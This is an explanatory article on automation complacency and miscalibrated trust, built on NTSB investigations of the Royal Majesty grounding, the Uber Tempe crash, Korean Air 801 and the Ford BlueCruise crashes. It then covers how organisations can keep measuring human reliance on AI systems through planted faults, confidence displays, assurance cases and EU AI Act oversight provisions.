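The NTSB concluded that the officers relied too much on the automated display. It was less certain why, saying that they "may have believed" that three and a half years of reliable GPS had made a second source of position unnecessary. That period is slightly longer than the ship had been in service, and much longer than some of the officers had been on board. The master and chief officer had joined in 1992, but the second officer, who dismissed the most warnings, had joined less than six weeks before the accident.

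The second officer may have trusted GPS as much as his colleagues did, but he hadn't learned to from years of using it on this ship. He may have picked up their trust during his three weeks of training with them, or found the map on the screen convincing. He said he had "checked the GPS and was on track", but trust doesn't fully explain why he lied about the buoy.

The accident had many other causes. The antenna cable ran across a roof where people could trip over it. The GPS receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer hadn't connected its external alarm. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's designers hadn't programmed the autopilot to read that mark. Someone had left the depth alarm at its harbour setting of zero. The usual setting of three metres might have given 40 minutes' warning. The cruise line had bought no formal training in the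 system. According to the NTSB, an external alarm would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. The ship would then probably have reached Boston safely, even if the officers had trusted GPS just as much.

### One operator instead of two in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car had one operator, who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras:

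- **6 seconds before impact:** The operator looks down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she has put her phone. The car is travelling at about 44 mph.
- **5.6 seconds:** The car's radar detects a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software classifies her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. Each time the classification changes, it ignores her earlier movements, so it can't predict her path correctly.
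- **1.2 seconds:** The software detects an imminent collision, but holds back from emergency braking for one second.
- **About 1 second:** The operator looks up.
- **0.2 seconds:** An alert sounds as the software starts a plan to slow the car gradually.
- **0.02 seconds:** The operator begins to steer. The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve needlessly. During that second the operator was the main safeguard, but she received no alert until it ended.

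Phone records showed she was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down at the console 34% of the time. The NTSB called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that she could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity if she had been paying attention.

The operator may have come to trust the car, since she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. She took out her phone before the drive began, which suggests that her attention didn't simply slip as the shift went on. But boredom and the expectation that nobody would notice could also explain why she took it out.

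An organisation can also rely on a system too much by removing checks it once considered necessary. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. The NTSB found that a new tablet display had made monitoring simpler, but that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard.

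Other safeguards were switched off or rarely used. Volvo had built the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered Volvo's and Uber's systems incompatible, because their radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber could have reviewed video of its operators but rarely did.

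Removing a second person can change how the first one behaves. In an invented example, one operator misses 10% of dangerous situations and the other misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If the company removes the second operator and the first stays as careful as before, the figure rises to 10%. If she starts using her phone because nobody is sitting beside her, it might rise to 34%. An assessor who assumed that her attention would stay the same would then predict 2.5 times the original risk, when the true risk was 8.5 times the original.

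Uber may have removed the second operator to save money, or because it thought that the tablet left too little work for two people. Its safety record may also have reassured it, though the NTSB's findings don't attribute the decision to trust in the software. From September 2016 until the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and the test car hit something in only two. But the cars had two operators for most of that time, so the record is weak evidence of how safe they would be with one.

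Uber may also have trusted its operators too much. It had never reprimanded this operator, and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. It based the reward on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which directly measured whether she watched the road.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The pedestrian had also crossed outside a crosswalk, and drugs may have impaired her judgement. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

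### The inhibited altitude warning at Guam

Too little trust in a system can also remove a check. At 1:42 am on August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit high ground about three miles from Guam's airport. Of the 254 people on board, 228 died, according to the NTSB's *Controlled flight into terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000).

Guam had a ground-based system that used radar to detect aircraft flying too low and alert the air traffic controller, who could then warn the crew by radio. Well before the flight, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, had inhibited the system's warning to reduce nuisance alerts. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, an account of the accident, attributes the decision to "reliability concerns".

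FlightGlobal reports that a second aid, the airport's glide slope, was out of service for an upgrade on the night of the crash. The glide slope is a radio signal that guides aircraft down at the correct angle. The crew still had guidance to the left and right, but had to manage the descent without the signal, in the dark and in bad weather. The captain descended too low. The first officer and flight engineer, who should have been checking his approach, didn't correct him in time, and the inhibited system couldn't alert the controller.

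The NTSB found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him. It found that the captain's fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to those failures. It also found that the FAA contributed to the accident by inhibiting the altitude warning and failing to manage the system adequately.

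The evidence about trust is more direct here than in the other two accidents because the FAA cited doubts about reliability as its reason for inhibiting the warning. Even if those doubts were justified, leaving the warning inhibited removed any chance that it would catch a low aircraft.

The benefits of switching off a warning system are easy to see, but the harm may stay hidden for decades. In an invented example, a system gives 1,000 nuisance alerts a year, and each takes 30 seconds of a controller's time. It also gives one true alert every 20 years, and half of the true alerts prevent a crash. Switching the system off saves about eight hours of work a year and causes one extra crash every 40 years on average. Staff notice the drop in alerts at once, but most of them would finish their careers there without seeing such a crash.

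Nuisance alerts can distract controllers and lead them to ignore true ones, so the case for keeping the warning isn't always simple. But there are usually options besides keeping a bad warning as it is or removing it. For example, engineers might be able to adjust it to sound less often over safe ground while still covering the hills near the approach.

Fighter pilots have also switched off ground warnings that gave too many nuisance alerts, but each pilot knew the warning was off, and only that pilot's aircraft was affected. The FAA's decision affected every aircraft approaching Guam, and a crew can't tell from the cockpit whether an alarm in the control room is working.

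### Hands-free driving in Texas and Pennsylvania

The NTSB has since investigated ordinary drivers' reliance on automation. Its most recent report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), covers two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. Both involved Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road with their hands off the wheel. In San Antonio, a Ford hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Ford hit a stationary car at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Investigators found no record that the driver or the car braked or steered before either impact.

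BlueCruise had a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, but a brief glance forward was enough to reset its distraction timer. The San Antonio driver, distracted by the car's infotainment screen, repeatedly looked away from the road and only briefly back at it. The camera also couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. A driver who wasn't paying attention could therefore pass the camera's check, just as Tesla drivers learned to pass the steering-wheel sensor's check by nudging the wheel.

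The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver showed overreliance "through excess dependence and failure to properly monitor the system". This describes the driver's behaviour, and someone who had little confidence in the car but became absorbed in the screen could have behaved the same way.

The Philadelphia crash is even harder to attribute to trust. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, along with distraction from overreliance on the automation. The driver was also speeding. A drunk driver might have hit the stopped cars even without automation.

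In both crashes, the driver of the car ahead had just swerved around the stationary vehicles. This suggests that an attentive driver could avoid them, though only narrowly, since the swerving driver in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. The car ahead may also have blocked the Ford driver's view until it swerved, leaving less time to react.

### Hindsight

An accident investigation can reveal a cause that an experimenter studying trust in GPS would probably not have thought to test, such as an alarm that compared two wrong positions calculated from the same data. Investigators can also estimate whether a safeguard would have worked, as Volvo did with its braking simulation. Recorded data can also correct people's memories. The Tempe operator said that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it for about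 19 minutes.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Anyone who reads about the Royal Majesty knows that the red lights were on Nantucket. The second officer had a screen that showed the ship on course, and he could explain away each warning separately. He told investigators that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy". The explanations became less believable as the warnings accumulated, but he received the warnings one at a time, without knowing that an accident would follow.

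Hindsight also affects what people call over-trust. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. The glance that preceded the crash lasted about five seconds. The longer glance was at least as careless, but nobody would have investigated either glance if the crash had not happened.

One way to limit hindsight bias is to judge people by the rules and information they had at the time. The Royal Majesty's officers had written instructions to call the master if they didn't see a navigation mark when expected, and the second officer clearly broke that rule. The company's instructions didn't require them to compare GPS with Loran-C, so criticizing them for not doing so relies on the customary practice of using two sources, which is a reasonable but less definite standard. In Tempe, Uber's procedures required operators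 to watch the road and keep their hands above the steering wheel. Watching television during a drive broke those rules whether or not the drive ended in a crash.

### The missing count of uneventful use

Accident reports can't show how often the same trust does no harm, because investigators seldom study journeys that end safely. The Royal Majesty's officers normally used GPS as the autopilot's position source during the ship's three years in service. Nobody counted how often they arrived safely without comparing GPS with Loran-C, or how many officers on other ships did the same.

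Part of the count is known for Tempe, where Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, according to the NTSB. One death is too few to estimate a rate precisely, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 2 million trips to 1 in 9,000. A rate of 1 in 50,000 would probably also be too high for Uber's testing in general, because people only look up this route's total after a death there.

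Measuring how much inattention adds to the risk requires knowing how common it is on uneventful trips, which even an exact crash rate wouldn't show. Suppose crash reports show that operators were using their phones in 60 of 100 serious crashes. If they also used them on 60% of uneventful trips, phone use would have no apparent connection with crashes. If they used them on only 10%, a trip with phone use would be more than 13 times as likely to end in a serious crash as one without.

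Studies that film ordinary drivers provide some of these comparison figures, but for different cars and drivers. Uber's videos of its own operators were a closer match. Before the fatal crash, Uber could have reviewed a random sample of them to estimate how often operators looked away, and to compare cars with one operator to cars with two.

The number of crashes involving partial automation in cars already on sale is uncertain. The NTSB found that manufacturers differ in how they learn about these crashes and how many they report, and that the federal data are "likely not comprehensive". An assessor who wants to know how often overreliance leads to a crash may therefore lack both the number of crashes and the number of trips on which drivers relied on the system just as much without crashing.

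## Methods for keeping trust and risk estimates current during operation

While its system is in use, an organisation can collect many of the counts that accident investigators lack. It can record how often staff check the system, plant a known fault to see who notices, and repeat both measurements after an update. It can then replace the assumptions in the original risk assessment with recent figures.

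### Why a safety assessment goes out of date

People who assess a system before release have to assume how closely its users will check it, because nobody has used it at work yet. Suppose Ruth's pipeline has four leaks a year, the model misses one leak in a hundred, and the company accepts at most one uncaught leak every 200 years. The model then misses a leak every 25 years on average, so Ruth must catch at least seven in eight of those misses. If she catches nine in ten by checking hourly, a leak goes uncaught about once in 250 years. If she catches only four in ten by checking once a shift, a leak goes uncaught about once in 42 years.

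Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026) observe in *Scenario-Based Human Factors Modelling of Safety-Security Escalation in Critical Socio-Technical Systems* that conventional safety and cybersecurity assessments often treat human performance as stable or secondary. In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) similarly criticise assurance, the work of justifying confidence in a system's safety, for often concentrating on technical measures such as overall performance.

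In *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, a paper from the US Department of Transportation and NASA, Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024) recognise that trust may rise or fall with a system's performance in operation. They describe assurance at design time, when analysts look for hazards in requirements, prototypes and test data, and assurance during operation, when analysts use data from the working system to look for hazards that the design work missed. Ruth's drop to one check a shift is such a hazard, since it didn't exist when the company approved the model. Yu and colleagues add that the risk depends on who is using the system, so an assessment based on experienced staff may be wrong for a new colleague.

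### An updatable process for assumptions about people

Many safety-critical industries use a safety case, also called an assurance case, to set out why they consider a system safe. *AssuranceOps building confidence in evolving AI*, by the Norwegian assurance and risk management company DNV, gives the example of a claim that a ship can navigate safely in fog. Test results, simulations and monitoring logs provide evidence for the claim. The safety case also includes an argument for why that evidence justifies confidence, and under what conditions.

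Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, apply this approach to assumptions about the people who use a system. Their process has roughly five steps:

1. Analysts take a variety of scenarios and assess how the design helps people anticipate events and stay in control. They use two tools, the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram.
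2. They use this assessment to identify what the safety case claims about human interaction.
3. They document the context in which each assumption holds, and the evidence for it.
4. The organisation monitors those assumptions while the system is in use.
5. Analysts repeat the assessment on a schedule to update the evidence, and also whenever a signal suggests that the safety case needs revision.

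One scenario for Ruth's control room might be a slow leak on a busy night. The screen looks the same whether the model has missed a leak or there is none, so the safety case may depend on a claim that the night operator will find a slow leak within an hour. That claim holds only if she checks the curves every hour, has time to read them properly, and knows which leaks the current version of the model tends to miss.

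The company can monitor each of these conditions. A yearly review would have found the drop in Ruth's checks, but perhaps months late. A signal such as "fewer than six checks a night for two weeks" would have prompted a review much sooner. The vendor's update should also prompt one, even though nobody in the control room noticed a difference.

The signal that prompts a company to review its assumptions matters more than the review schedule. If the model misses a leak only once in 25 years, a company that waits for an uncaught leak before reviewing its assumptions may never review them. Changes in how people check the model's output happen much more often, so they can give an earlier warning.

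### Continuous assurance at DNV

DNV (2026) proposes four foundations for trustworthy AI in safety-critical industry. The first is a model of the whole system, including the people and equipment the AI interacts with and the setting it operates in. The second is a risk model that divides a complex system into manageable parts and accounts for uncertainty. The third is a structured argument that links claims to evidence and assumptions. The fourth is continuous assurance, which means monitoring the system in real time, updating the evidence and re-evaluating the risks.

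DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* proposes combining assurance cases with MLOps, the routines engineers use to deploy, monitor and update machine-learning models. DNV contrasts this with a stamp of approval that stays valid for a fixed term, such as five years.

Both approaches require an organisation to keep checking its assumptions after release. DNV starts with the whole system and its governance, while Post and colleagues concentrate on what people can anticipate and control. In Ruth's case, the company needs information about both the system's operating conditions and how she uses it. Ordinary model monitoring might detect an ageing sensor or a heavier grade of oil, but it wouldn't detect that she had stopped opening the pressure curves unless somebody had decided to record that.

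*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes reusable templates that link safety claims to live metrics. A company could similarly link the claim about slow leaks to a count of Ruth's checks, so that a fall in the count would automatically put the claim under review. Somebody would still have to decide how large a fall matters. They could use the earlier calculation to work back from the number of uncaught leaks the company will accept to the share Ruth must catch.

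### What an organisation can measure

The table lists four indicators that an organisation can track, with the main weakness of each.

| Indicator | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance and override rates | Whether people use the system's output differently from before | Careful and careless users can have the same rate |
| Time spent checking | Whether people still look before they accept | Experienced staff may need less time, and an open screen doesn't prove that anybody is reading it |
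| Response to known faults | The missed-failure probability | Planted faults may be easier or harder to spot than real ones |
| Reliability after each update | Whether the system's failure rate has changed | A small sample can miss rare failures |

The acceptance rate is usually the easiest measure to collect and the hardest to interpret. In an invented example, two of Omar's colleagues, Lena and Jonas, each review 1,000 prescriptions, of which the AI system has entered 20 incorrectly. Each rejects 20 entries, so both have an acceptance rate of 98%. Lena checks every entry against the scan and catches 18 of the wrong ones, so she misses 10% of the system's failures. Jonas hardly looks, and rejects an occasional entry to appear careful. His rejections are effectively random, so on average they include fewer than one of the wrong entries, and he misses about 98% of the failures.

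A change in the system's reliability can reveal the difference between Lena and Jonas. If an update doubles the number of wrong entries to 40, Lena's acceptance rate falls to about 96% because she catches more of them, while Jonas's stays at 98% despite the extra errors. A manager who saw only Jonas's steady rate might mistake it for a good sign.

Planting known faults measures the missed-failure probability directly, but a small number gives only a rough estimate. If staff miss 4 out of 20 planted faults, the best estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44%. If they miss 40 out of 200, the interval narrows to about 15% to 26%. A hospital could therefore estimate the rate for a whole department within a few months, but would need much longer to judge one pharmacist fairly.

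To measure reliability after an update, the hospital could have a second pharmacist carefully check the first 300 entries, about a day's work in Omar's example, and call for a review if at least four are wrong. If the update had raised the failure rate from 0.5% to 2%, this test would detect the change about 85% of the time. If the rate were still 0.5%, the test would cause an unnecessary review about 7% of the time. Engineers could also run the new version on old prescriptions with known answers before installing it. This would put no patient at risk, but it would not reveal problems with new drugs or a new type of form.

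The hospital can then multiply the two estimates to find the share of entries that are uncaught errors. When it approved the system, 2% of entries were wrong and Omar missed 20% of those, so 0.4% of entries were uncaught errors. If recent tests show that 2% of entries are still wrong but Omar now misses 50% of them, the share is 1%, two and a half times what the hospital approved. The hospital could return to the previous version, restore closer checking or stop using the system until it understands the problem.

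A short trust questionnaire would also help the hospital distinguish growing trust from workload or fatigue, which might call for more staff at night. In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) argue that organisations should manage trust actively as people and AI systems work together. Their framework covers how the team works and successive phases of performance. It is theoretical, so an organisation would still need its own data to decide when to act.

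### Showing failures in training

In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether people check an automated aid more closely after seeing it fail in training. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended responses. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis.

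People who had seen the aid fail during training checked it significantly more, though the training didn't remove complacency completely. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to have checked too little, but not everyone who checked too little followed it.

The extra checking takes time even when the system is right. If training made a pharmacist spend 20 more seconds on each of 300 entries a day, it would add 100 minutes of work a day. Trainees may also see failures far more often in training than they would at work, and so trust the system too little. An instructor can reduce this problem by telling them how often the system fails in actual use and which tasks it tends to get wrong.

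The benefit may also fade, as drivers' memory of the limits of adaptive cruise control did. A hospital might therefore need to repeat the training, and to change the examples after an update so that staff don't practise finding faults that no longer exist.

### Planting test cases in routine work

At many airports, software sometimes inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener tries to spot it as they would a real threat, and the software then reveals that it was a test. The tests give screeners regular practice and feedback, and produce a record of how many inserted threats each screener misses.

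In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task resembling baggage screening. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that brief periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback improved how people searched afterwards, when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

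Wolfe and colleagues concluded that rarity made people less willing to report a target, not less able to distinguish one. Making people more willing to report targets reduces misses but tends to produce more false alarms, which this research suggests is the main drawback. In the risk formula, the probability of a missed failure falls while needless overrides rise. The experiments also don't show how many more weapons airports find because of test images, since real weapons are too rare for an easy comparison.

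Baggage screeners look for threats themselves, whereas Omar checks an AI system's work, so the effect on him might be different. But the procedure could be much the same. His hospital could plant ten wrong entries a day among the 300 he reviews. The software would have to withdraw any he approved before they reached a patient, as the researchers did with the dangerous commands they planted among a coding agent's prompts. If the withdrawal failed, a patient could be given an overdose.

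Planted faults also make the system look less reliable than it is. If it fails 0.5% of the time, ten planted errors a day raise the share of wrong entries Omar could encounter to about 3.8%. He may lower his trust to match unless the hospital tells him afterwards which errors it planted. Staff who know about the tests may also check more carefully, in which case the measured probability of missing a failure would apply only while the tests continued.

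### Showing the system's confidence

A confidence display shows how likely a particular output is to be right, so that people can check doubtful cases more closely. In *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids by presenting dynamic system confidence information* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter tested one with 30 instructor pilots in a motion-based simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a neural network that helped to detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other fifteen saw an up-to-date display of its confidence.

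Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the system's accuracy better. The evidence comes from a simulator study with a small number of pilots.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust in an AI model, but that better calibration alone wasn't enough to improve the decisions they made with it. To correct a prediction they know is doubtful, people still need knowledge that the model lacks.

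The main danger is that people will stop checking outputs marked as confident. Suppose Omar's system makes 20 errors in 1,000 entries and marks 15 of them as uncertain. If he checks only the uncertain entries and catches 90% of the errors there, he misses 32.5% of all errors. If an update then makes the system overconfident, so that it still makes 20 errors but marks only 5 of them as uncertain, he misses 77.5%, even though he checks the uncertain entries just as he did before. A hospital using this kind of display has to test the confidence scores after each update, as well as the accuracy of the entries.

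### Monitoring drivers' attention

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues ran three test-track experiments, with 106 participants, to test how well drivers step in after using highly reliable automation they were supposed to supervise. After about 30 minutes, the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag.

Reminders to pay attention kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, despite reminders or explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Victor and colleagues attribute this to drivers expecting the car to deal with the danger. A camera can detect where a driver is looking, but not whether the driver expects the automation to brake.

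In the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, the car ahead also swerved around a stationary vehicle. Better attention monitoring could have helped a driver looking at a screen, but the test-track results suggest that it would not have helped every driver who was watching the road.

Frequent reminders can annoy drivers or lead them to do only what the sensor requires, as the Tesla drivers did by nudging the wheel. In-car cameras also raise privacy concerns, particularly if an employer or insurer can obtain the recordings.

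### Side effects and how long the benefits last

*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, an August 2026 review by Ahmed, Anni and Rony, warns that reducing one risk can increase another. Detailed explanations are supposed to help people judge an AI system's output, but they can overload people and lead them to accept the output without enough thought. Requiring people to engage with a recommendation can reduce over-reliance and protect their skills, but can also increase their workload and frustration.

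An organisation that combines several interventions may therefore get less benefit than it expects. If Omar had to record his own answer, read a confidence score and respond to planted errors, he might rush each step to get through his 300 prescriptions. Ahmed and colleagues also describe a possible cycle in which exhausted people rely more on AI, which then increases other risks. They acknowledge that the strength and direction of the links in their model are largely untested. The possibility of such a cycle is a reason to measure workload, but the model can't yet be used to predict how many errors people will miss.

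The review also criticises the field's dependence on short laboratory studies, because loss of skill and changes in trust may appear only after months or years of use. The interventions described here were also tested on plant operators, pilots and test-track drivers in short experiments, which don't show whether people would behave the same way a year later. Ahmed and colleagues call for studies that follow people in real organisations, along with computer models of how risks feed back into one another.

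A large hospital group could run such a study during an ordinary rollout by giving failure training to different sites at different times and planting errors at every site before and after the training. Distinguishing a 20% missed-failure probability from a 40% one would take about 80 planted errors in each group, or somewhat more because each pharmacist would see several. Repeating the test after six and twelve months would show whether the benefit lasted.

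### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure automation bias. A provider might try to meet the article's provision on this bias with a warning in the instructions and a training session, even if staff later accept nearly every wrong output. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must usually verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This protects against one careless reviewer but is less effective if both reviewers trust the system.

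Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they go on the market. Providers must systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and use it to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements. Those requirements include human oversight, so a provider could reasonably collect override rates or the results of planted tests, though the article doesn't specifically require either. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, but the article has no similar requirement to analyse changes in how much people rely on the system.

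The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as some AI systems in hiring and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery and medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. Article 72 monitoring applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it depends on the same dates.

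UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to give increasingly urgent warnings if the driver isn't. Manufacturers must also monitor the safety of these systems in use and report to the authority that approved them. The regulation applies only in countries that have adopted it, which don't include the United States.

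The two articles and the UN regulation don't require anyone to measure trust. Regulation 171 comes closest to requiring a measurement of reliance, because the car must track whether the driver is paying attention. But it mainly covers inattention at a particular moment, not whether a driver watches the road less in the twelfth month than in the first.

Measuring that change would require records that link a driver's behaviour to the software in use at the time. In a statement published by UCLA, a contributor to a 2026 safety workshop argues for moving from fragmented evidence after crashes to continuous safety learning. The contributor lists operational data and the history of a car's software and configuration among the evidence that matters. Investigators need that history because an update can change how the car behaves or how strictly it monitors the driver.
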